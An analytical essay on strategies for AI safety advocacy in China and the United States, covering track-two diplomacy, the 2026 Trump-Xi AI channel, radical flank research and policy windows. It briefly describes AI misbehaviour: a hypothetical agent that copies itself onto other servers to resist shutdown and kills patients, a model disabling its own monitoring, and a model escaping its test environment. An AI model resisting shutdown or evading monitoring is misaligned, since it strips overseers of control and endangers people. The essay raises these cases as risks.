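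Former officials hold unofficial talks, often called "track two" diplomacy. The main advantage of these talks is that former officials can try out ideas that serving officials would have to refuse. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has run such talks on military AI with Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded the agreement. The unofficial talks had dealt with similar questions, but neither government has said what part they played.

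For a foreign group without such contacts, the best partner is often a Chinese organisation that already works on the subject, such as Concordia AI. It can explain a foreign test to a Chinese laboratory in the laboratory's own terms, and it knows which proposals are hopeless. Because it needs to keep official goodwill, foreigners should neither expect it to campaign against government policy nor rely on it as their only source about China.

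### Pugwash and Soviet arms control

The Pugwash conferences are the usual model for such meetings. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The Soviet participants needed official approval to attend and reported back to their government. Some Western officials therefore dismissed the meetings as propaganda, but the reports could also carry foreign arguments to the Soviet government.

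Missile defence is a good test because the Soviet position changed. From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash meetings that defences would make the arms race worse, since each side would build more missiles to get through them. Many of their Soviet colleagues found this absurd. As late as June 1967, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the argument at a summit with President Johnson. Five years later, the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences. According to Matthew Evangelista, Soviet scientists who had heard the American argument helped bring it into the debate in Moscow.

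There are other explanations for the treaty. The Soviet defence system around Moscow was expensive and worked poorly. The United States had started building its own in 1969, which gave Soviet leaders a new reason to want limits. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline later made some kind of retreat under Gorbachev very hard to avoid. Evangelista's evidence supports a narrower claim, that scientists gave Soviet leaders a reason to choose particular limits and sometimes a way to check them, such as a method for monitoring a test ban, which economic decline alone could not have provided.

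AI advocates lack some of the advantages that Pugwash had. Several of its American participants advised presidents, and few had a commercial interest at stake. Training runs are also much harder to observe than missile sites, which could be counted by satellite. Most importantly, the Pugwash scientists proposed limits that would bind both sides.

Political disputes can end such contacts quickly. In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began working together on guarding nuclear material and verifying arms control. The exchange collapsed after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Although the scientists had not caused the dispute, they could not save the programme.

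### The pacing proposal of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. He warned that, without a slowdown, large groups of AI agents working together might be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

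In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He thought such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". A Chinese official reading the essay would see both a request for help with a slowdown and a plan to keep China behind.

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied to the essay within two days, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry also attacked the essay.

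The state-run Global Times went further. Its article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted twelve mentions of China in the essay and quoted several critics. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, called the argument contradictory because Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow its progress. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, said Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese models. Her institute hosts foreign researchers for closed-door talks on frontier AI, so a Western advocate would normally hope to work with someone in her position, but the essay had given her a reason to criticise Amodei in public.

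Global Times also changed the meaning of a quotation. Amodei had called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", comparing it with other autocracies. The newspaper left out the comparison and reported that he thought China had the most advanced AI. Most Chinese readers will see only the extracts that state media choose, so a foreigner writing about cooperation should assume that state media may quote any sentence without its context.

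Xiao's objection has some force because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but the warning could be right even if the company profits from the danger.

Amodei's two requests are also less contradictory than Xiang suggests. A country that is well ahead can slow down and still keep its lead, and its rival has more reason to negotiate. Anthropic had made a similar argument in May 2026, when it proposed a lead of 12 to 24 months and said this would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. But China would gain little. It would have to accept a slowdown while it was behind, with controls in place to keep it there. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique of an earlier Amodei essay, points to the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another and provoke the arms race they were meant to prevent.

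The framing may also have hurt the proposal in the West. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The adviser acknowledges that the study was about the public, not the leaders who would negotiate.

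Amodei may have been writing mainly for Washington, where few would listen to a call to work with China unless it also sounded tough. That approach didn't work at first either. The next day President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### What the two governments agreed

About two weeks after the essay, Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments opened the kind of channel that Amodei's critics in Beijing said they wanted. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders had discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May without signing anything. After the state visit, each government published a list of results. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose main sentences on AI appear in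 IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main sources for that meeting are Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) and remarks by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

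| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Talks (September)** | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026" | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026" |
| **Warnings (September)** | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| **Human control (November)** | Both leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control, with no mention of a military agreement |

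The September records differ on AI only in the dialogue's name and in whether the next exchange was due "by" or "in" November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about machines more capable than people, despite its American title. The phrase "next exchange" implies an earlier one, probably the talks that the two countries' trade negotiators had held a few days before, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive.

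Both governments therefore agreed to talk and to warn each other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wants each government to have a quick way to alert the other when a model from its own country is involved in a serious incident. The article reports no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up.

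The November agreement is much less certain. Bessent told CNBC the day after the meeting that the leaders had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. That would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear agreement, but China's published account doesn't confirm it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader deal on "minimum guardrails". That phrase appears in neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks as carried by AsiaOne, so advocates can't yet reliably cite it as an agreed commitment.

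On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls and restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Amodei had asked for much the same. Xi still met Trump and talked about AI safety, so chip controls alone cannot explain why Beijing rejected the essay so angrily.

Even a private advocate who chose every word perfectly would get a cooler reception than the American president. This is partly because official warnings are reciprocal: Washington warns about an American model, and Beijing warns about a Chinese one. Governments also have tariffs and Taiwan to discuss, and China wanted the summits for reasons that had little to do with AI.

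Outsiders can help most with the details the governments have left open. Scientists from both countries could draft a shared definition of a serious incident, a form for reporting one, and a list of facts a company could disclose without revealing how its model works. Some of this discussion has begun, and China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers an October Brookings event on the subject.

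### Do Western methods transfer to China?

Jacques Thibodeau, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that Western methods of persuasion do not work in China. He is clearly right about campaigning. Open letters and demonstrations work by threatening politicians with embarrassment or lost votes, but in China, foreign ones mostly embarrass the local people who agree with them. Moral appeals from the West also meet a widespread belief that Western countries ignore their own principles when it suits them.

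Some Western arguments also work poorly in China. Many American researchers imagine AI systems rapidly improving their own software until they far surpass people. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists more often expect human-level AI to emerge through robots and contact with the physical world. China has fewer advanced chips and a strong robotics industry, which may help explain the difference. A warning that depends on rapid software self-improvement will seem less plausible to people who expect slow progress through robotics.

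The reply to Thibodeau is that Chinese experts have already spread the ideas. In the *Financial Times*, Samm Sacks (2026) of the think tank New America describes a report on frontier AI risks, released in September and linked to China's internet regulator. She thinks a reader could easily mistake it for an American or European memo. The report covers attacks on power and transport systems and a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and recommends testing AI systems before release. In November the party journal *Qiushi* printed its own warning about human survival.

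Thibodeau is mostly right about methods and his critics about ideas. But the spread of an idea doesn't prove that foreign advocates spread it. Chinese scientists read the same papers as scientists elsewhere, and some worried about powerful AI before most Western campaign groups existed. Foreigners probably helped most by producing research and by creating international meetings and institutions that Chinese experts could cite.

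Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Americans tend to fit each new development into a story about approaching human-level AI, while Chinese leaders have not settled on that story. This suggests presenting evidence before conclusions. Officials would have to accept much less if advocates showed them that a particular model had disabled its own monitoring, and how to repeat the result, than if advocates lectured them on extinction.

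Publishing safety techniques can also help without persuading anyone. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another of Thompson's interviewees, says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can build on American work on alignment and security. If so, they may adopt a well-documented method simply because it is free. But they may then leave the hardest problems to American companies, which may not solve them in time.

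### "China will not slow down"

Foreign advocates may have more influence over what their own countries believe about China. Thompson sets out an argument he often hears in America:

1. The United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore the United States can't slow down.

The third step is probably right if it means that China won't slow down alone. DeepSeek's founder told investors in a leaked meeting that he was devoted to building human-level AI, and the Chinese government has ambitious targets for AI adoption. But China's willingness to accept a limit that also bound American companies is untested, because neither government is known to have offered one.

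The second step is weaker because it assumes that even a short delay could let China win permanently. Sheehan accepts that each country has a real incentive to keep racing, but he doubts that superintelligence would give either a decisive advantage, and he says nuclear security specialists find that idea hard to accept. If Chinese laboratories are fast followers, an American slowdown would also leave them with fewer advances to follow. Many safety measures, such as protecting models from theft or reporting accidents, would reduce the American lead only slightly.

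Sacks hears a cruder version, that American researchers want to protect humanity while China only wants to protect the Communist Party. She says people use this claim to block new safeguards in the United States. As she acknowledges, censorship is central to Chinese AI regulation, but the government also regulates other harms. Some Chinese companies were so worried about new rules on companion chatbots that they removed their AI agents from app stores.

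The mirror argument in China is that the United States leads in AI and restricts China's access to chips, so American warnings are a way to keep that lead, and China should catch up before it considers any limits. American officials keep supplying evidence for this view. Global Times cited Bessent on the importance of staying ahead, and after the Shenzhen meeting he said again that US laboratories needed to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Like Xiao's criticism of Amodei, the argument fails because a warning that suits a rival can still be true.

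Each country's argument against cooperating gets stronger when people in the other country repeat theirs. An American senator who says that China will never cooperate gives a Chinese official a reason not to try, and the official's refusal then appears to prove the senator right. Advocates can at least avoid repeating these arguments, but they should not promise Americans that Beijing is ready for a treaty, because the evidence doesn't support that claim and opponents can easily refute it. It is safer to press for steps that make sense whatever China does, and for an offer specific enough that Beijing would have to accept or refuse it. The incident channel could provide an early test of cooperation if either government is willing to use it to report an embarrassing failure of its own.

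## Choosing, combining and timing the routes

No route suits every proposal, so an advocate has to identify the decision a proposal needs, and then the people who control it. For example, a proposed rule might require developers to test whether each new AI model can help people make dangerous viruses, and to give a regulator the results before release.

1. Write down the exact decision. "Better AI safety" is too vague to be one. "The CAC adds a virus test to its checks before launch" is a decision, and so is "Congress passes a bill requiring the test".
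2. Name the people who can make the decision and everyone who can stop it. In China the CAC would draft the rule and the NDRC could object. In the United States the list includes 41 senators and the president.
3. Find out what evidence they accept. A CAC official may trust a result from a Chinese laboratory. A senator may care more about a hospital director from home.
4. Pick the route that reaches them, and check that someone on it is willing to carry the proposal.
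5. Decide beforehand what would count as failure, for example that no official has asked for the draft after a year, or that a new text mentions the risk and leaves out the test.
6. Set a date for stopping. Staff and donors who believe in a campaign can always find a reason to continue for another year.

Recording how committed each official is helps with the fifth step. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, uses four levels: aware of the problem, convinced by it, actively working on it, and willing to accept political damage for it. The essay counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but only about three at the top level. A campaign that reported only the 40 would make a law seem much closer than it was.

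### A calculation with invented numbers

An advocate can compare two plans by multiplying three estimates for each: the chance of being heard, the chance of adoption once heard, and the chance of enforcement once adopted.

- Expert advice in China: 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.015
- A bill in the US Congress: 0.5 × 0.06 × 0.7 = 0.021

The bill comes out ahead, at 2.1 per cent against 1.5 per cent, but nobody can guess such numbers accurately enough to trust so small a gap. Changing any one of them by a factor of 1.4 in the right direction makes the two plans equal.

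| Estimate | Starting value | Value at which the plans tie |
|---|---|---|
| **China, access** | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| **China, adoption** | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| **China, enforcement** | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **US, access** | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| **US, adoption** | 0.06 | 0.043 |
| **US, enforcement** | 0.7 | 0.5 |

An advocate should therefore prefer China if they already know a CAC official and put the probability of access at 0.1, or if they think Congress would pass only one such bill in fifty.

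The two rules may also differ in how much harm they would prevent. If the Chinese rule would prevent more than 1.4 times as much as the US bill, it is the better choice despite its lower chance of success. American companies build the most capable models, which favours the US bill. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and no one can recall a model once its weights are public, so a test before release may prevent more harm in China.

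The stages also affect one another. China's leaders mostly hear proposals they have invited, which is one reason to put adoption as high as 0.6. Suppose an institute doubles its access to 0.1, but officials adopt the extra, uninvited proposals only 20 per cent of the time. The total is then 0.015 + (0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.02, still slightly below the figure for the American bill. In the United States the trade-off is usually between adoption and enforcement. A sponsor who drops the power to block a release may make the bill much easier to pass but leave the regulator little to enforce.

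Pursuing both plans would give a 3.6 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, if the outcomes were independent and the organisation could do both equally well. Few organisations could, because the plans require different skills and a loud campaign in Washington may make a Chinese partner nervous.

### The dispute over inside and outside work

People who work on AI safety have argued for years about whether to persuade officials quietly or campaign in public. In 2023 Holly Elmore of PauseAI argued that the field had neglected public campaigning. In her view, politicians need voters' support to resist an industry lobby, and a company that can refuse outside testers today might welcome them if its customers were angry. She thought that demanding a pause would put the burden of proof on developers and make lesser rules look moderate. She also argued that if safety advocates stayed quiet, the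 public would hear about AI only from companies and politicians.

Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. PauseAI reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its campaigners but said she could not act without public support. Industry also has far more access than its critics. Of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society, according to a campaign group's figures cited in the CeSIA essay.

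Elmore called polarisation the biggest danger. She wrote that if Donald Trump endorsed a pause, many of his opponents would turn against it overnight. She thought that AI would become a party issue anyway and that a broad coalition was the best protection.

Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), makes a different objection, that a movement would use up credibility the field already has. When the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws, senators believed the opposition was genuine. If safety funders had already been building a protest movement, supporters of the ban could have called that opposition manufactured. Leicht also doubts that a movement could keep to the right demands. AI policy has to change with the technology to stay useful, but followers who joined for one demand may see a change as betrayal. They also have no measure like road deaths for judging whether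 a new demand is working. Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow concerns, such as young people, artists or workers.

Technical demands go out of date quickly, as Leicht says. A movement built around a computing threshold from 2023 would now be defending the wrong number. But a demand for independent testing before release would have lasted better, so this is partly a reason to choose demands carefully. Narrow groups would not solve the problem of manufactured support either if the same donors funded all of them without disclosing it.

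Insiders have a credibility problem too. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* argues that AI safety advocates seek power more than most campaigners do, partly because they focus on elites with similar motives. Outsiders who see a small, well-funded network placing people in government have reason to ask whom it answers to.

In 2026 the argument turned to work that outsiders cannot see. CeSIA's co-founder said that about 70 per cent of its work consisted of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. The results he claimed included specific changes to an international questionnaire for AI companies, such as a question on protecting whistleblowers. A critic who works in the same French circles replied that credit was very hard to assign, and that the larger successes under discussion probably did not come from CeSIA. The co-founder largely agreed, saying that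 CeSIA had been absent from most of the important meetings and that public pressure may have made insiders' access possible.

He measures success partly by how often official documents use CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for briefing legislators, objects that officials copy language they already find acceptable, so a high count may show that the adviser has adapted to the officials. Better evidence would be a clause that officials first resisted and then adopted, with a dated memo showing who proposed it.

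Alfour also thinks most organisations misjudge the problem. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), he writes that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk, while think tanks act as if policymakers already know about it and need careful persuading. ControlAI's first results partly support this. According to *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, it sent unsolicited emails to British parliamentarians, got 60 meetings, and persuaded 20 of those it met to sign a statement. That is good access, although people who accept such a meeting are probably more open than those who ignore the email. A sceptic replying to Alfour's post wanted legislators to make AI takeover one of their main issues, and was unimpressed by two debates in the House of Lords, which debates several subjects every working day.

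The two kinds of work often depend on each other. CeSIA commissioned a poll in which French respondents backed limits on dangerous AI by about nine to one, and uses it to reassure political advisers that they can safely support such limits. An American adviser could use the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), in which 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. Neither use requires protests, but politicians find a poll much less reassuring once an opponent starts spending money, and organised voters then help.

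### Do extreme groups help moderate ones?

Elmore's claim that a radical demand makes lesser ones look reasonable is a version of the radical flank effect, the way an extreme group changes support for moderate groups in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied separately. In the climate experiment, the extreme tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group.

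Extreme tactics made people like the group using them less and the moderate group slightly more. Support for the moderate group, a peaceful climate group, averaged 73 out of 100 when the other group's tactics were extreme and 69 when they were mild. Support for climate policies did not fall. But extreme aims, such as ending all fossil fuel use within a year, had no clear effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. This counts against Elmore's version, because PauseAI has a radical demand but uses lawful tactics.

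Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a French experiment with 8,001 people, a moderate group gained nothing from extreme protests, and support for climate policies fell further as the protests became more extreme. *They’re going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, found a benefit only when the moderates openly distanced themselves from the radicals. In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) repeated part of an earlier study that had found a gain of half a standard deviation. Kane found almost no gain, but with 127 participants could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues measured.

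The best evidence from a real campaign comes from Britain, where the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* compares the answers 1,415 people gave before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) published the study in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. A UN climate summit during the same weeks may explain some of the rise. Campaigners would most want support for climate policies to increase, but it did not increase among people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil.

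Most of these studies show people both the radical and the moderate group within minutes, which makes the contrast stronger. Readers of ordinary news often see a report about one protest and nothing about a moderate alternative, as Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) point out in *Do Words Matter?*. Extreme protest may still make people think about the problem, since Nylund and colleagues found that it raised concern about the climate even as it lowered support for the movement (reported in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, 2025). Violence is the clearest danger because it makes harm to moderate groups more likely, according to a research review summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*.

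This effect is therefore too unreliable to plan on. It is small where it exists, and it seems to depend on the public seeing the moderates as separate from the radicals. That separation is difficult in AI safety, where moderate and radical groups share donors, friends and arguments. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The man police arrested had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack at once, but opponents can still use the messages to link the group to it.

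#### Could it work in China?

None of these experiments took place in China, where the effect would have to work on officials more than on voters. Chinese officials sometimes treat a grievance separately from the people who organise around it, as they did with the delivery riders. So a moderate adviser might gain if leaders feared unrest and wanted a harmless way to respond.

The risks are much greater, however. What counts as radical depends on the country. In Singapore even a one-person protest needs a police permit, so a small rally that would look mild in London can seem extreme there. In China a petition with many signatures could seem just as extreme. Censors would probably remove news of the radical group before the public could compare it with the moderates, and the police might question the moderates as well. Moderates could distance themselves only by denouncing people who were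 already in danger. A foreign group that protested to make Chinese scientists look reasonable would be risking those scientists' careers.

### Policy windows

Timing can matter more than the choice of route. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why Washington ignores some proposals for years and then passes them quickly. He described three mostly separate streams of problems, solutions and politics. Problems gain attention through disasters and statistics, then lose it. Specialists develop solutions whether or not anyone has asked for them. Politics changes with elections, public mood and new officials. When the three streams come together, a policy window opens, and a policy entrepreneur with a finished proposal can attach it to a problem that already has attention.

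Kingdon's pattern also fits China fairly well, although he studied an open system. Beijing's 2013 smog led the government to quadruple an existing target for cleaner air, and He Jiankui's gene-edited babies led legislators to add prison terms to an existing ban. But China's leadership has much more control over the political stream and can close a window by stopping discussion.

A policy window also opens mainly for the danger people have just seen. According to the CeSIA essay, Claude Fable 5 briefly drew attention to AI in 2026, but policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. After a cyberattack, advocates have a good chance of getting governments to require security tests, but a much smaller chance of getting them to require tests for dangerous biology.

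Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, thinks that lasting international rules on AI may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore, argues against waiting and points to the UN's talks on AI, where every country has a seat. Chatham House's forecast may well be right, but waiting would still be a poor plan. The first crisis could be too large to recover from, and officials may then turn to a text already written by a censor or a company's lawyers.

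### One incident in two systems

Suppose that in 2027 an AI agent that manages hospital computer networks copies itself onto other companies' servers when engineers try to switch it off. Hospitals in several cities lose access to their records for two days, and eleven patients die. Engineers eventually stop the agent, but nobody yet knows whether it was avoiding shutdown or following a badly written instruction to keep the service running.

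If this happened in China, the public would probably hear first from patients' families and hospital staff online. Censors would start removing their posts once people began to gather or blame the government. Operators of critical systems have to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within an hour, so Beijing might know the basic facts long before it published any. Most experts would wait for the leadership's wording before commenting. An adviser with access could use that time to send a short internal report on the incident that proposes one measure.

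The CAC could turn the nearest text, the May 2026 guidance on AI agents, into a binding rule within months by adding a test, a deadline and a penalty. The government might overreact by suspending AI agents nationwide, including harmless ones that clinics depend on, and then running a campaign that bans large numbers of apps. It could also hide the cause, punish the engineer who leaked it and blame foreign software. Other countries might then run the same agent without knowing the danger, unless Beijing used the new incident channel with Washington.

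In the United States, hospitals, security researchers and the company would speak publicly within hours, often contradicting one another. Legislators would call for hearings the same day. A large developer would also have to report the incident to California and New York. The White House could act fastest, using export controls as it did against Anthropic. Congress would probably take months and would start from the state laws or from earlier draft bills that included a power to block releases.

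The United States could overreact by issuing an order against one unpopular company while its rivals kept selling similar agents, or by creating a secret licensing power with no appeal. Legislators might also define "autonomous system" so broadly that ordinary hospital software became illegal. A well-known British example of overreaction is the ban on certain dog breeds that Parliament rushed through in 1991 after a series of attacks. Critics have complained ever since that it targets a dog's appearance more than its behaviour. The European Commission could act without a new law, because the AI Act already lets it order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

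An advocate can prepare for both versions now. A useful draft would let a named regulator suspend one type of agent for 30 days, require an independent investigation, and lapse after a year unless legislators renewed it. The expiry date matters because officials will know much more about the cause by then. The draft should also be short enough for an official to read quickly in an emergency.

### Ethical limits

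The days after such an incident would also be the easiest time to mislead people. A campaigner could announce that the agent "tried to survive", and most reporters would print it. It would be accurate to say only that the agent copied itself during a shutdown and that nobody yet knows why. If investigators later found that a badly written instruction had caused this, the exaggeration would discredit the next warning too.

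A risk of extinction is a weak justification for even a little dishonesty, because the people who would judge when it is justified are the ones most convinced of their own estimates, and officials can't correct a mistake in evidence that someone has distorted. False evidence also takes the decision away from voters and ministers while leaving them responsible for it.

Advocates can honestly choose what to say first, as long as the listener hears the whole argument. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 trial in which Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Extinction did worst, scoring 14 out of 100. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a longer message worked with both conservative and liberal American men and women.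 It started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to a model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. Such focus groups can't show how large the effect would be among voters.

It becomes deceptive when the advocate never reaches the last part. The CeSIA essay describes a joint submission by around ten organisations to an international consultation. Most had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but the submission named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign the submission. The others could reasonably leave a subject out of a first letter, but an official who later asks why they care should get a full answer. A group that campaigns on jobs because it fears extinction should say so on its website and name its funders.

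Advocates also must not put other people in danger to make a point. That rules out pressing a Chinese colleague to sign a statement, leaking a private remark, or encouraging a frightened young supporter to break the law. It also rules out violent language, because an audience that takes a warning of extinction literally may take violent remarks literally too. The Center for AI Safety, an American group, parted ways with its new director of public engagement after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording.
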